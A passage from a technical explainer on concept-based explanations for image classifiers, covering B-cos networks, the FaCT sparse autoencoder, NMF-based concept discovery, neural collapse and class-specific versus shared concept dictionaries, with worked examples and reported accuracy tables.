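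The same holds for any number of layers. If *T*(*x*) is the product of all the layers' matrices for an image *x*, the network's output is exactly *T*(*x*)*x*, a weighted sum of the pixel values. The cosines, and therefore the matrix, change from image to image, which is why Böhle and colleagues call the network "dynamic linear".

Ordinary ReLU networks come close to this. A ReLU multiplies each number by 1 or 0 depending on its sign, so for any one image the whole network amounts to a matrix plus a constant. The constant is the combined effect of all the biases and can't be attributed to any pixel. Böhle and colleagues measured its size in small B-cos networks that classified CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The normalisation layers in these networks, which rescale activations, still had biases. With batch normalisation, the most common kind, the constant accounted for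 most of the gap between the scores of the top two classes, so an explanation based only on pixels would have left out most of the reason for the choice.

Their convolutional networks therefore have no biases. Normalisation layers can still divide by the standard deviation, because for a given image this is multiplication by a number. Attention layers, the core of transformers, can also be used, since for a given image each one outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. Vision transformers still have one leftover term, the learned vector they add to each patch to encode its position. What these vectors contribute to the output can't be attributed to any pixel.

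B-cos networks also have more readable weights than ReLU networks. A unit reaches its maximum only when its weights point the same way as its input, so training a class's logit to be high pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class. Böhle and colleagues tested the explanations on grids of nine photographs from different classes, measuring the share of positive evidence for a class that fell in that class's photograph. The B-cos explanation of a ResNet-50 scored 90.2%. Integrated Gradients, a standard heatmap method, scored 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on an ordinary ResNet-50. Raising *B* strengthens the alignment but slightly lowers accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.8% at *B* = 1.25 to 92.4% at *B* = 2.5.

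An exact sum can still be a poor explanation. Some of these networks learned to take large positive contributions for every class from the edges of the image, then used the object to lower the logits of the wrong classes. Their heatmaps showed the edges as the main evidence, which was correct but not useful. Böhle and colleagues fixed this by changing the training targets to push the logits of wrong classes toward zero rather than toward strongly negative values. FaCT has a similar problem with concepts that are active in every image.

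### A sparse autoencoder without biases

A B-cos heatmap shows where the evidence is but doesn't name it. FaCT adds the concepts with an autoencoder, which processes the vector *a* at each position of the activation grid separately:

*u* = TopK(ReLU(*Ea*)), *â* = *Wu*

The encoder *E* has one row per concept, and *W* holds the concept vectors as its columns, as before. After the ReLU, TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, which limits how many concepts a position can use. Many other autoencoders instead use an L1 penalty on the sum of the coefficients, which encourages sparsity without limiting the number of concepts. Every position in every image uses the same *E* and *W*.

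Autoencoders normally have a bias in both the encoder and the decoder, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues remove both. A decoder bias would add the same vector to every reconstruction, so part of the logits could not be attributed to any concept. With an encoder bias, part of a concept's coefficient could not be attributed to any pixel. ReLU and TopK don't cause this problem because, for a given image, they only multiply each coefficient by 1 or 0.

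The later layers receive *â* instead of *a*. They keep the weights of the original B-cos network, so FaCT trains only *E* and *W*.

### Why the contributions add up

For a given image, the layers after the autoencoder act as one matrix. Let *t*ᵧᵢ be the part of that matrix that links position *i* to class *y*. The logit is then

logit of *y* = Σᵢ *t*ᵧᵢ · *â*ᵢ

The reconstruction at each position is itself a sum of concept vectors, *â*ᵢ = Σₖ *u*ᵢₖ*w*ₖ. Putting this into the first formula and collecting the terms for each concept gives

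logit of *y* = Σₖ [ Σᵢ *u*ᵢₖ (*t*ᵧᵢ · *w*ₖ) ]

The expression in square brackets is the contribution of concept *k* to class *y*. It multiplies the amount of the concept at each position by the effect of one unit of the concept there, then sums the products over all positions. The previous section used a similar product, a coefficient times *w* · *q*, for the penultimate layer of any network, where the final weights *q* are the same for every image. In FaCT, *t* changes with the image, so the formula also holds at earlier layers.

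In the invented bus example from the first section, the activation at one position is (6, 3, 4, 1). The dictionary contains wheel (2, 0, 1, 0), yellow (0, 3, 1, 0) and a third concept, road (0, 0, 0, 1). If the encoder's rows are (1/2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1/3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1/2), the coefficients are 3 for wheel, 1 for yellow and 0.5 for road. If TopK allows two concepts per position, it sets road's coefficient to zero, and the reconstruction is (6, 3, 4, 0).

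Let the rest of the network be a single B-cos unit for "school bus", with *B* = 2 and weights (2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 0). Its dot product with the reconstruction is 7.33 and the cosine is 0.939, so the logit is 6.9. The contributions are

- wheel: 3 × 5/3 × 0.939 = 4.7
- yellow: 1 × 7/3 × 0.939 = 2.2

and they add up to 6.9. The fractions 5/3 and 7/3 are the dot products of the unit's weights with the two concept vectors.

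Deleting a concept, however, does not lower the logit by exactly that concept's contribution. Without wheel, the reconstruction is (0, 3, 1, 0) and the logit is 1.7, a fall of 5.2, while wheel's contribution is 4.7. Without yellow, the logit is 3.7, a fall of 3.2, while yellow's contribution is 2.2. The two falls add up to more than the whole logit because deleting either concept changes the angle between the reconstruction and the weights, which also changes how much the remaining concept contributes. A contribution is therefore a concept's share of the logit in this image, and it only roughly predicts how far the logit would fall without the concept. In deletion tests, described in a later section, FaCT's contributions still ranked concepts better than Sobol indices or gradients did.

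The layers before the autoencoder are also B-cos layers, so a concept's total activation is likewise a sum of pixel contributions. FaCT draws these as a map at full image resolution, while CRAFT's maps are enlarged from a coarse grid. In vision transformers, however, position vectors also contribute to the activation, so the pixel contributions don't account for all of it. These vectors enter before the first transformer block, so the sum from concepts to logits isn't affected.

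A designer can also place autoencoders at two layers and split the activation of a concept in the later layer into contributions from concepts in the earlier one. In one of the paper's examples, an early concept for curves contributes 2.9% of the activation of a late concept for wheels.

### Training the dictionary

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues started from published B-cos versions of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and of ViTc-S, a small vision transformer with four convolutional layers at the front. They trained a separate autoencoder for each layer they studied.

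The training data are activation vectors from ImageNet's training images, excluding 50 images per class held out for validation. Early layers have large grids, so keeping every position would take too much storage. The method therefore samples a fixed number of positions from each image, favoring those that contribute more to the predicted class. Each resulting dataset takes up to 170 GB. A patch of sky that the classifier ignores will rarely appear in the data, so few of the dictionary's concepts will represent it.

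The autoencoder learns to reconstruct these vectors without class labels. Training took 16 passes through the data with batches of roughly 33,000 vectors, although many runs stopped improving earlier. The authors tried dictionaries of 8,192 and 16,384 concepts, limits of 8, 16 and 32 active concepts per position, and learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0001. For each limit, they selected the two best runs on the held-out images, preferring those with fewer faulty concepts when quality was similar.

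The chosen limit on active concepts varied by layer. In the last block of both convolutional networks, 16 active concepts out of 16,384 were enough. One and two blocks earlier, the limit was 32. At the fourth of the transformer's ten blocks, limits up to 32 gave low accuracy, so the limit was raised to 64.

### What it costs in accuracy

FaCT loses accuracy in two steps. Replacing standard layers with B-cos layers costs some, and inserting the autoencoder costs more. Böhle and colleagues measured the first step on ImageNet with 90 passes of training:

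| Network | Standard | B-cos |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% |
| ViTc-S | 75.7% | 74.5% |

The accuracy gap depends on the training recipe and the architecture. After 600 training passes with stronger data augmentation, the B-cos ResNet-50 reached 79.5%, compared with 80.9% for the standard network. The B-cos versions of two other networks scored further below their standard counterparts, by 5.2 points for a small vision transformer without convolutional layers at the front and 5.0 points for ConvNext-Tiny, a modern convolutional network. Much of this loss in accuracy seems to come from removing the biases. A standard ResNet-50 trained without them reached only 73.5%, 2.4 points less than the B-cos version.

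The second step lowers accuracy by less than 3 points in all three networks and at every layer that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compare. After both steps, FaCT is within about 4.5 points of the corresponding standard network, though this estimate is rougher for DenseNet-121 because no standard checkpoint trained with the newer recipe was available. The loss in the second step is small considering that the later layers never adapt to the reconstruction. Training these layers together with the autoencoder might recover some of that loss. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suggest single-stage training as future work, though mainly to make the concepts more interpretable.

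Allowing more active concepts raises accuracy, and earlier layers need more of them to reach the same accuracy. The limit applies to each position, so a whole image can use many more concepts. The last block of a ResNet-50 has 49 positions for an image of the usual size, so with a limit of 16 concepts per position, one image can activate up to 784 different concepts. Two blocks earlier there are 784 positions, so all 8,192 concepts could in principle appear in a single image.

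An explanation that long is impractical to read, but any one logit depends mostly on a small part of it. The paper also finds that covering 80% of a logit's positive contributions takes far fewer concepts than are active in the image. A chart of only those concepts is short enough to read, but their contributions don't add up to the logit. The chart should therefore also show the total contribution of the omitted concepts, including those that count against the class.

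Fine-grained classes could be harder for a shared dictionary, because the reconstruction may lose the small differences between them. FaCT tested this on CUB, which contains photographs of 200 bird species, using a B-cos ResNet-34 and dictionaries of 1,024 or 2,048 concepts. With 16 concepts active per position, accuracy fell by less than 1 point at the last two blocks. Many of the concepts were body parts shared between species, such as heads, beaks and legs on a branch. Earlier layers had more background concepts, such as branches and water. According to an earlier study cited in the paper, a standard ResNet-34 and two well-known interpretable classifiers all score below 77% on these birds. FaCT compares well with them, but the networks may have been pretrained differently.

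### Dead and always-active concepts

Some training runs produce many dead concepts, which never activate on any input. These don't affect predictions, but they leave the dictionary with fewer usable concepts than its nominal size. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues attribute the problem partly to TopK, which can keep selecting the same concepts, so the ones it never selects cannot improve.

Always-active concepts, meaning those active in more than 60% of the activation vectors, do more damage to the explanations. In some early layers, a few of them contributed to every decision. Deleting concepts from the second block of DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 in order of contribution made accuracy collapse after only a few deletions. The sudden collapse disappeared when the always-active concepts were kept.

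FaCT hypothesizes that these concepts represent the average activation. An ordinary autoencoder can store the average in its biases, but FaCT's has none, so a few concepts have to supply it for each image. This resembles the B-cos networks that used image edges as a substitute for a missing bias. In both cases, the constant that a bias would have supplied appears in the explanation instead. The lack of biases may be only part of the cause, since FaCT also reports traces of very frequent concepts in other published work.

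An always-active concept can rank near the top for a bus, a lemon and a wolf, and its example images may have nothing in common. It also takes up one of the 16 or 32 places at each position where it is active. A simple precaution is to count how often each concept activates before showing any explanations, then list the always-active ones separately as a kind of baseline while keeping them in the sum. Removing them from the network would ruin its predictions.

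Retraining also changes the dictionary. When concepts were matched between dictionaries trained on the same layer with different TopK limits, the stability score (maximum 1) was 0.76 for an early layer of DenseNet-121 and 0.70 for the last layer. Many concepts therefore reappear from run to run, but a report that refers to "concept 4,012" is valid only for one trained autoencoder.

FaCT guarantees that the logit contains nothing from outside the dictionary and that the contributions are exact, but not that a person can understand the concepts. Participants in the paper's study gave some concepts low interpretability scores, and the paper leaves open whether a model without such concepts could be as accurate. FaCT also can't explain an ordinary network already in use. Someone would first have to retrain or fine-tune the network with B-cos layers, which would produce a different classifier.

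### Naming concepts in CLIP's space

*Discover-then-Name* (2024), an earlier method that shares two authors with FaCT, reaches a shared basis without B-cos layers. It has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the vectors that CLIP's image encoder produces for a large collection of pictures. It uses an L1 penalty to keep the coefficients sparse.
2. Give each concept the name whose CLIP text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the concept's own vector, choosing from a large list of texts.
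3. For each new classification task, train a linear classifier on the concept coefficients.

The first two steps don't involve the task's classes, so one dictionary can be shared between tasks, such as classifying birds and classifying rooms, as well as between classes. LaBo also works in CLIP's space, but it starts from phrases written by a language model, which may describe things CLIP can't detect. Discover-then-Name first finds directions in CLIP's activations and then names them.

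The link from concept to prediction is simpler than in FaCT. Each logit is a weighted sum of the concept coefficients, plus any constant the classifier adds, so deleting a concept lowers the logit by exactly that concept's contribution. Each weight is the same in every image, so a table of weights describes how the classifier scores a class in general. FaCT has no such table because the effect of a unit of the wheel concept depends on what else is in the image.

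The link from pixels to concepts is weaker. CLIP's image encoder is an ordinary opaque network, so any map of where "wheel" appears has to come from an approximate heatmap method. The classifier on top is also newly trained, so the explanations apply only to its own predictions, which may differ from those of any classifier the user already had.

As with LAD, good scores are no evidence that the names are right. A concept that matches nothing on the list still receives the nearest text. FaCT had a similar problem when it used another CLIP-based tool to label some of its own concepts with common English words, choosing the best of the tool's top three suggestions for each. One concept was labelled "jerseys", which fits, but another, which the paper describes as limbs, was still labelled "flexible".

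*Concepts from Representations* (2026) keeps the autoencoder on CLIP vectors but replaces the nearest-text step. For each concept, a multimodal language model summarises what the highest-scoring images have in common, and another language model scores the descriptions. This should produce richer names than a single nearest phrase, and the names no longer depend on a list written in advance. But the summary may describe something the images share by coincidence. The multimodal model also receives only the images, not what the encoder computes from them.

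### A concept graph for a few classes

The third route uses the same factorization as CRAFT but applies it to all classes together. Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) take this route in *Beyond Heatmaps* to build their classifier, a graph-based concept bottleneck model (G-CBM). They cut training images of all classes into overlapping 70-by-70-pixel patches, pass each patch through a frozen network and apply NMF to the activations. This gives them a single non-negative basis of only 6 to 16 concepts.

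For a new image, non-negative least squares gives each patch a score for every concept, and scores below a threshold become zero. G-CBM then builds a graph with one node per concept. To compute a node's content, it multiplies each patch's activations by the patch's score for that concept, averages the results across patches, and applies a mild nonlinearity. A graph attention network then uses learned weights to pass information between nodes and combines them into a prediction.

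Although the patches come from all classes, the procedure favours concepts that belong to one class. It chooses the number of concepts using a formula that scores a basis higher when each concept's strongest patches come mostly from a single class. This makes sense for telling two classes apart, but it discourages the kind of sharing between classes that FaCT was built to show.

Hossain and colleagues tested G-CBM on three skin photo datasets, where the task is to separate melanoma from ordinary moles, and on a two-class subset of ImageNet containing ambulances and recreational vehicles. They report AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

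| Model, with ResNet-50 | HAM10000 (skin) | PH2 (skin) | Derm7pt (skin) | Two ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.891 | 0.903 | 0.828 | 0.980 |
| G-CBM | 0.923 | 0.960 | 0.868 | 0.983 |
| Same concepts, linear classifier | 0.850 | 0.887 | 0.810 | 0.971 |

The average relative gain over the ordinary network is 3.7%, but it depends on which network is used. With DenseNet-201, G-CBM did better on two of the four datasets and worse on the other two, and with the smaller MobileNet-V2 it did worse on all four. The largest gain is on PH2, which has 200 images and so about 30 for testing.

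The authors attribute the advantage over a linear classifier to the graph, because it can represent combinations of concepts. That may be right, but their linear version also pools the nodes into one vector first, which discards information about what each concept contributed. A linear classifier that kept the nodes separate would have been a fairer comparison.

The threshold shortens explanations. On PH2, raising it from 0 to 0.5 cut the average number of active concepts from ten to two, while the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 0.887 to 0.925. On the ImageNet pair, a threshold of 0.1 lowered F1 from 0.944 to 0.935.

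G-CBM gives each concept an importance score, the total size of the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to that concept's node. The scores have no sign and don't add up to the prediction. They still carry some information, since removing nodes in order of importance lowered the model's confidence faster than removing them at random on all four datasets, although random order is an easy baseline to beat.

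A more serious weakness is that a G-CBM node contains more than its own concept. It receives the whole activation from every patch where the concept is present, whereas the later computation in FaCT and Discover-then-Name receives only the amounts of the concepts. For a patch with the bus activation (6, 3, 4, 1), a wheel score of 3 and a yellow score of 1, the wheel node gets 3 × (6, 3, 4, 1) and the yellow node gets (6, 3, 4, 1), before averaging. Both include the fourth component, which no concept in the basis covers, and the yellow node also includes the first component, which comes entirely from the wheel.

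Deleting the wheel node therefore doesn't remove the wheel from the prediction, because the yellow node still carries the same information. This is the leakage described in the first section, and here the architecture causes it. G-CBM does guarantee that a patch with no score above the threshold has no effect on the prediction. For the remaining patches, the concept scores determine how much each activation counts in each node, but the prediction can depend on anything in those activations.

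## How the images and the layer decide which concepts appear

CRAFT and G-CBM both apply NMF to image crops, but CRAFT factorizes one class at a time and G-CBM factorizes all classes together. They can therefore find different concepts even on the same network and layer. NMF minimizes the total squared error over all the rows of its table, so whether a part of an object gets its own concept depends on how many rows show it, how many concepts the fit may use and how well the layer separates it from other parts.

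### Floors, hoops and nets

An invented example shows how much the choice of images affects which concepts appear. Suppose each activation has three numbers. Every crop of a floor has the activation (1, 0, 0), every crop of a hoop (0, 1, 0), and every crop of a net (0, 0, 1). The class "basketball" supplies 50 floor crops and 50 hoop crops. "Volleyball" is much rarer and supplies 5 floor crops and 5 net crops.

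| Fit | Concepts found | Squared error, basketball (of 100) | Squared error, volleyball (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two concepts per class | floor and hoop; floor and net | 0 | 0 |
| Three shared concepts | floor, hoop, net | 0 | 0 |
| Two shared concepts | floor, hoop | 0 | 5 |

The class-specific bases fit perfectly but list "floor" twice. In this example the two floor vectors are identical, so the duplicate is easy to spot. In a real network they would differ a little, and someone would have to decide whether they are the same concept. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran CRAFT on a ResNet-50 for these two classes and found what looks like a floor concept in each basis.

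Two shared concepts can represent only two of the floor, the hoop and the net. Leaving out the floor would give a squared error of 55, the hoop 50 and the net only 5, so the fit leaves out the net. The total error is then under 5% (5 out of 110), even though net crops are half of volleyball's crops and each has a coefficient of zero for both concepts. It makes sense to check a shared basis's error for each class, because a low total can hide a failure like this.

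Giving the classes equal weight helps only partly. If each volleyball crop counts ten times, the totals become 100 for floor, 50 for hoop and 50 for net. With two shared concepts, the fit then keeps the floor and has the same error whether it drops the hoop or the net. A blend of hoop and net, (0, 1, 1), also gives that error, so the fit could return a concept whose top crops are a mixture of hoops and nets.

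Class-specific bases can also lose rare parts. If two of the 100 basketball crops showed a scoreboard, a basis of two concepts would drop it for the same reason the shared basis dropped the net.

Images from other classes can also help NMF separate features. It can separate two features only if some crops show them in different proportions. If every crop of a fire engine had red paint and a ladder in the same proportion, a basis for that class would merge them into one concept. Adding crops of strawberries, which are red and have no ladder, could let a shared basis separate the red from the ladder.

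### Changing the number of concepts

In *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018), Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk applied NMF to the activations of image classifiers four years before CRAFT. They took small sets of related photographs and increased the number of concepts one at a time. For a set showing a gymnast, one concept covered most of the body. Two concepts separated the midsection from the limbs, three separated the arms from the legs, and a fourth marked the beam.

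The order is not always this regular. When photographs of motorbikes were factorized into three concepts, two marked the top and bottom of the wheels. With four concepts, one marked people, who appear in 60% of those photographs. The factorization has no information about what the label means. It finds whatever recurs in the images, so a class-specific basis will usually include the class's typical surroundings. Collins and colleagues warn that a single concept may even mark the background instead of the object.

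### Comparing reconstruction at equal sizes

Papers sometimes compare the reconstruction error of class-specific and shared bases, and the result depends on what they hold equal. Let *E*ᵧ(*W*) be the smallest squared error with which a dictionary *W* can rebuild the activations of class *y*. If every dictionary has *r* concepts, then

Σᵧ min over *W* of *E*ᵧ(*W*) ≤ min over *W* of Σᵧ *E*ᵧ(*W*)

The left side of the inequality fits a separate dictionary to each class, and the right side fits one dictionary to all classes. When every dictionary is the same size, class-specific bases reconstruct at least as well as a shared basis, because each class could use the shared dictionary as its own. This follows from how the fits are defined, so it isn't evidence that a network represents its classes separately.

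The comparison changes if both approaches use the same total number of concepts. With *C* classes and *r* concepts each, the class-specific bases contain *Cr* concepts in total. Joining them gives one possible shared basis of that size, which has the same error if each crop uses only its own class's concepts. The best shared basis of size *Cr* is therefore at least as good, and it can be better because it doesn't need duplicates. In the example, three of the four concepts in the joined basis are enough.

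These sizes are realistic. For one comparison, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained CRAFT with 16 concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or 16,000 in total. Their own shared dictionary for the last block of a ResNet-50 has 16,384 concepts.

In practice, a shared basis may still do worse, partly because of a sparsity limit. FaCT allows 16 active concepts per position in that block, while CRAFT normally uses 25 concepts per class and lets a crop use all of them. A joined dictionary that needs more than 16 concepts for some crop exceeds FaCT's limit, so it can't serve as the shared basis.

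The other is imperfect training. An autoencoder computes its coefficients in a single step, without being given the crop's class, instead of solving a least-squares problem for each crop. If the joined dictionary contains two identical floor entries with identical encoder rows, both activate on every floor crop and the reconstruction has twice as much floor as it should. Training can correct this but isn't guaranteed to find the best dictionary. NMF can also stop at a poor solution, so even the first inequality can fail in an experiment. Both inequalities also apply only to the crops used for fitting, so a basis fitted to ten volleyball crops may reconstruct the next ten poorly.

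### Neural collapse near the output

The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of images, because a classifier tends to pull the images of each class together by its last layers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found this pattern in three families of networks on seven image collections, including ImageNet. They named it neural collapse and described four parts:

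- The activations of each class's training images gather around a single point, the class average.
- After subtracting the overall average, the class averages have equal lengths and equal angles between them. With *C* classes, the cosine of each angle is −1/(*C* − 1), or about −0.001 for 1,000 classes, which is almost a right angle.
- The final layer's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's average.
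- The classifier simply picks the class whose average is nearest.

Neural collapse continues after a network classifies every training image correctly, because training keeps pushing the error measure towards zero. Signs of it appear even before that stage. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that collapse is a matter of degree, and according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), its extent depends on the network's size, the error measure and the training procedure. "Model collapse" is a different problem, in which generative models deteriorate when trained on their own output.

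The basketball example shows the effect on concepts. Basketball's average activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and volleyball's is (0.5, 0, 0.5). Suppose a later layer moves every crop nine tenths of the way to its class average. The crops become

- basketball floor: (0.55, 0.45, 0)
- basketball hoop: (0.45, 0.55, 0)
- volleyball floor: (0.55, 0, 0.45)
- volleyball net: (0.45, 0, 0.55)

A basketball floor now resembles a basketball hoop (cosine 0.98) much more than it resembles a volleyball floor (cosine 0.60).

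In the class-specific basis, one concept at (0.5, 0.5, 0) accounts for 99% of the squared size of basketball's activations. The difference between floor and hoop is in the remaining 1%, where noise can easily hide it. Under complete collapse, one concept would explain all of the activations, and it would just mean "basketball". Removing it would remove the evidence for the class, so it would do very well in a deletion test, but it would tell the reader nothing new.

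A shared basis can also end up describing individual classes instead of what they have in common. Before the shift, the best two shared concepts were floor and hoop. After it, the best two lie close to the two class averages and leave an error under 1%, while floor and hoop would leave 4.5%. Under complete collapse, a shared dictionary with one concept per class would fit perfectly, so the classes would not share any concepts. The equal angles between class averages would also erase similarities between classes, so basketball would be no closer to volleyball than to lemon.

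Real networks probably don't collapse this completely on the inputs that matter here. Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on whole training images, used fewer than half of ImageNet's images and trained without data augmentation. Networks trained in the usual way, on altered and cropped images, may collapse less. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that collapse often occurs on training images but not on test images. It was sometimes incomplete even on training images, as with the VGG network on CIFAR-10.

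CRAFT's published ImageNet examples come from training images, where collapse should be strongest. Factorizing held-out images might therefore reveal more variety within a class, though none of these studies tested this. Crops also help reveal variety, since a crop of bare floor differs from any whole photograph of a basketball game. CRAFT found the engine and the blade of a chain saw, so its late layer still separated some parts. FaCT also benefits from describing each grid position separately, because two images can have the same average activation even if their individual positions differ.

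The obvious remedy is to move to an earlier layer, as Fel and colleagues do recursively for unclear concepts. This may not remove the problem entirely, since Hui and colleagues report preliminary evidence of a weaker collapse in earlier layers. Reconstruction error is lowest in a ResNet50's last block, as mentioned earlier, but this could partly reflect detail lost to collapse, since activations that vary less are easier to rebuild from a few concepts.

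### Measuring how widely concepts are shared

A shared dictionary can contain concepts that activate for only one class. To measure this, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use concept-label entropy. Let *p*ₖ(*l*) be the share of concept *k*'s total activation that comes from images labelled *l*. The entropy is

*H*ₖ = −Σₗ *p*ₖ(*l*) log *p*ₖ(*l*)

where log is the natural logarithm. A concept that activates for one class has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over *n* classes has an entropy of log *n*. This gives 0.7 for two classes, 2.3 for ten and about 6.9 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which is the maximum.

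In the original basketball example, hoop and net have an entropy of 0. Floor gets 50 of its 55 units of activation from basketball, so its entropy is 0.30. If both classes had the same number of crops, floor's entropy would be 0.69. Entropy therefore depends on how many images each class supplies, but this matters little for ImageNet because its classes are similar in size.

FaCT's dictionaries cover a wide range of entropies, even near the output. One concept, "fox head", activates for only two classes, while "animal eyes", "fur" and "white shirt" activate for many. In DenseNet-121, an earlier block has a larger share of high-entropy concepts than a later one. This fits ACE's finding that earlier layers are better at grouping textures and colours, which many classes share. But the last block of the vision transformer still has shared concepts, such as human hands and car wheels, alongside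 a class-specific one for the brown fur of Saint Bernards.

Both low and high entropy can be misleading. A ping-pong ball concept may have low entropy just because few other classes contain ping-pong balls, which is weak evidence of how the network organises its classes. The always-active concepts described in the previous section would score near the maximum without representing anything recognisable. Entropy also measures where a concept is active, not its effect on the logits, and a concept can be active in a class's images without affecting that class's logit.

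In *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (2021), Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues trained a ResNet18 together with a small set of concepts, which had to contain enough information to reconstruct the image and reproduce the network's prediction. Each concept matched a single class on CIFAR-10, but classes shared concepts on ImageNet, where one concept covered tigers, cheetahs and several kinds of cat. They attribute the difference to CIFAR-10's classes having few high-level features in common.

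That is at best a partial explanation, since CIFAR-10 includes both cars and trucks, which have wheels. The number of concepts is a simpler explanation. Sarkar and colleagues used 10 concepts for CIFAR-10's 10 classes but only 100 for ImageNet's 1,000. If each of those 100 concepts had activated for only one class, they could have identified roughly 100 classes, giving an accuracy of about 10%. The concepts alone reached 59.7%, so most classes must have depended on combinations of shared concepts. The CIFAR-10 result may also partly reflect neural collapse, which other researchers have observed in the same type of network on the same images. A fairer test would vary the number of concepts on each dataset and measure the entropy instead of judging from sample images.

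### Reading a shared dictionary class by class

A shared dictionary can still produce a separate list of concepts for each class. Choi and Lim (2025) use one this way in *ConceptScope* to find out what image collections contain. They trained one SAE, without class labels, on CLIP's activations for ImageNet. They kept 3,103 of its 32,768 concepts, discarding those that never activated strongly and those that activated too often to be informative.

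A concept's strength in a class is its average activation over that class's images. In the basketball example, with a shared dictionary of three concepts, floor and hoop each have a strength of 0.5 in basketball, and floor and net each have a strength of 0.5 in volleyball. Averaging within each class keeps volleyball's small number of images from affecting these strengths. The lists resemble CRAFT's, except that "floor" is now the same entry in both. If the dictionary never learned a net concept, however, averaging can't recover it.

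The next step is to separate the object from its surroundings. For the 20 strongest concepts of class *y*, Choi and Lim use the concept's activations to mask parts of the image and compute two ratios, averaged over images of the class:

- necessity = *P*(*y* | whole image) / *P*(*y* | image without the concept's region)
- sufficiency = *P*(*y* | concept's region alone) / *P*(*y* | whole image)

Here *P* is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the class name. The average of the two ratios is the concept's alignment score. Concepts that score above a threshold, which depends on the mean and spread of the class's scores, are "target" concepts, and the rest are "context" concepts. A context concept is also a "bias" concept if its strength for the class is at least one standard deviation above the average for context concepts.

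In one photograph of a freight car, the similarity is 0.25 for the whole image, 0.20 without the region for "freight train" and 0.27 for that region alone. The ratios are 1.25 and 1.08, so the alignment score is about 1.17 and "freight train" is a target. Masking the railway tracks or the graffiti hardly changes the similarity, and keeping only those regions lowers it, so both are context.

These categories depend on both the concept and the class. About 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtle photographs show a beach, so "beach" is a bias concept for that class, but it could be a target concept for a class such as "seashore".

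The method recovers known biases fairly well. In NICO++, a dataset in which each class has a typical background, 73% to 74% of the images the method retrieved for a background showed that background, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method. The method also found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class across ImageNet and two datasets of scenes and food. That average is hard to interpret because the threshold is relative to each class, so a class with varied backgrounds can still have one or two that stand out from the rest.

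Choi and Lim also tested whether the categories matter for ordinary classifiers. They split each class's test images by whether the target and bias concepts were strong or weak, then measured the accuracy of 34 ImageNet models on each group. Accuracy was highest when both were strong, and lower when the target concepts were strong but the bias concepts were weak. This is consistent with the models relying on familiar surroundings, although photographs in unusual settings may also be harder for other reasons. The dictionary describes CLIP's activations, so researchers can use it to choose which backgrounds to investigate in another classifier, but not to learn how that classifier represents them.

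## What accuracy is lost when a class may use only its own concepts

ConceptScope's class-by-class lists only describe images. A designer can also build such lists into a classifier, so that each class's score depends only on its own concepts, but this usually lowers accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured the loss by giving the same concepts to two classifiers. One could use any concept for any class, and the other could use only the concepts written for the class it was scoring. The restriction lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points with one set of concepts and 6.8 with another, averaged over eight datasets. They think the lost accuracy came from cues that a classifier shouldn't rely on, such as the jungle around a tiger, but their results fit other explanations equally well.

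### The same concepts in two classifiers

Their own classifier, ALBM (Attribute-formed Language Bottleneck Model), takes its concepts from text, as LaBo does. A language model uses LaBo's phrases to draw up one list of attributes for the whole dataset, such as colour, size and head. It drops attributes that a photograph can't show, such as smell, and then describes every class by each remaining attribute. For example, it describes the colour of a sooty albatross as "dark grey". CLIP scores how well an image matches each description.

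The shared classifier adds up the weighted strengths of all the concepts in the pool, as in the first section:

logit of *y* = Σₖ *w*ᵧₖ*c*ₖ

In the class-specific classifier, the sum covers only the attributes *j* of the class itself:

logit of *y* = Σⱼ *v*ᵧⱼ*c*ᵧⱼ

Here *c*ᵧⱼ measures how well the image matches the description of attribute *j* for class *y*, and *v*ᵧⱼ is that description's weight. An image of a parrot gets one colour score for "parrot" and another for "albatross", and each score counts only towards its own class.

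Zhang and colleagues ran both versions with ALBM's concepts and with LaBo's, which made four classifiers. All four used the same image vectors from CLIP and learned their weights from 16 training images per class. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | LaBo's concepts, shared | LaBo's concepts, class-specific | ALBM's concepts, shared | ALBM's concepts, class-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
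| Aircraft | 45.6 | 41.2 | 53.5 | 40.0 |
| CUB (birds) | 78.2 | 69.5 | 83.4 | 69.7 |
| DTD (textures) | 67.6 | 66.3 | 68.6 | 69.4 |
| Flowers102 | 92.6 | 95.7 | 98.1 | 92.4 |
| Food101 | 87.6 | 82.9 | 89.1 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 80.9 | 86.0 | 84.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.5 | 49.5 | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| ImageNet | 71.0 | 69.2 | 76.5 | 70.0 |
| Average | 71.7 | 69.4 | 77.2 | 70.4 |

Restricting each class to its own concepts lowered accuracy in 13 of the 16 comparisons. The largest losses, of more than 13 points, were on aircraft and birds with ALBM's concepts. Accuracy rose with LaBo's concepts on Flowers102 and CIFAR-100, by 3.1 and 4.0 points, and rose slightly with ALBM's on DTD. The table has no measure of spread, and results from 16 images per class depend on which images are used, so the small gain on DTD could be chance.

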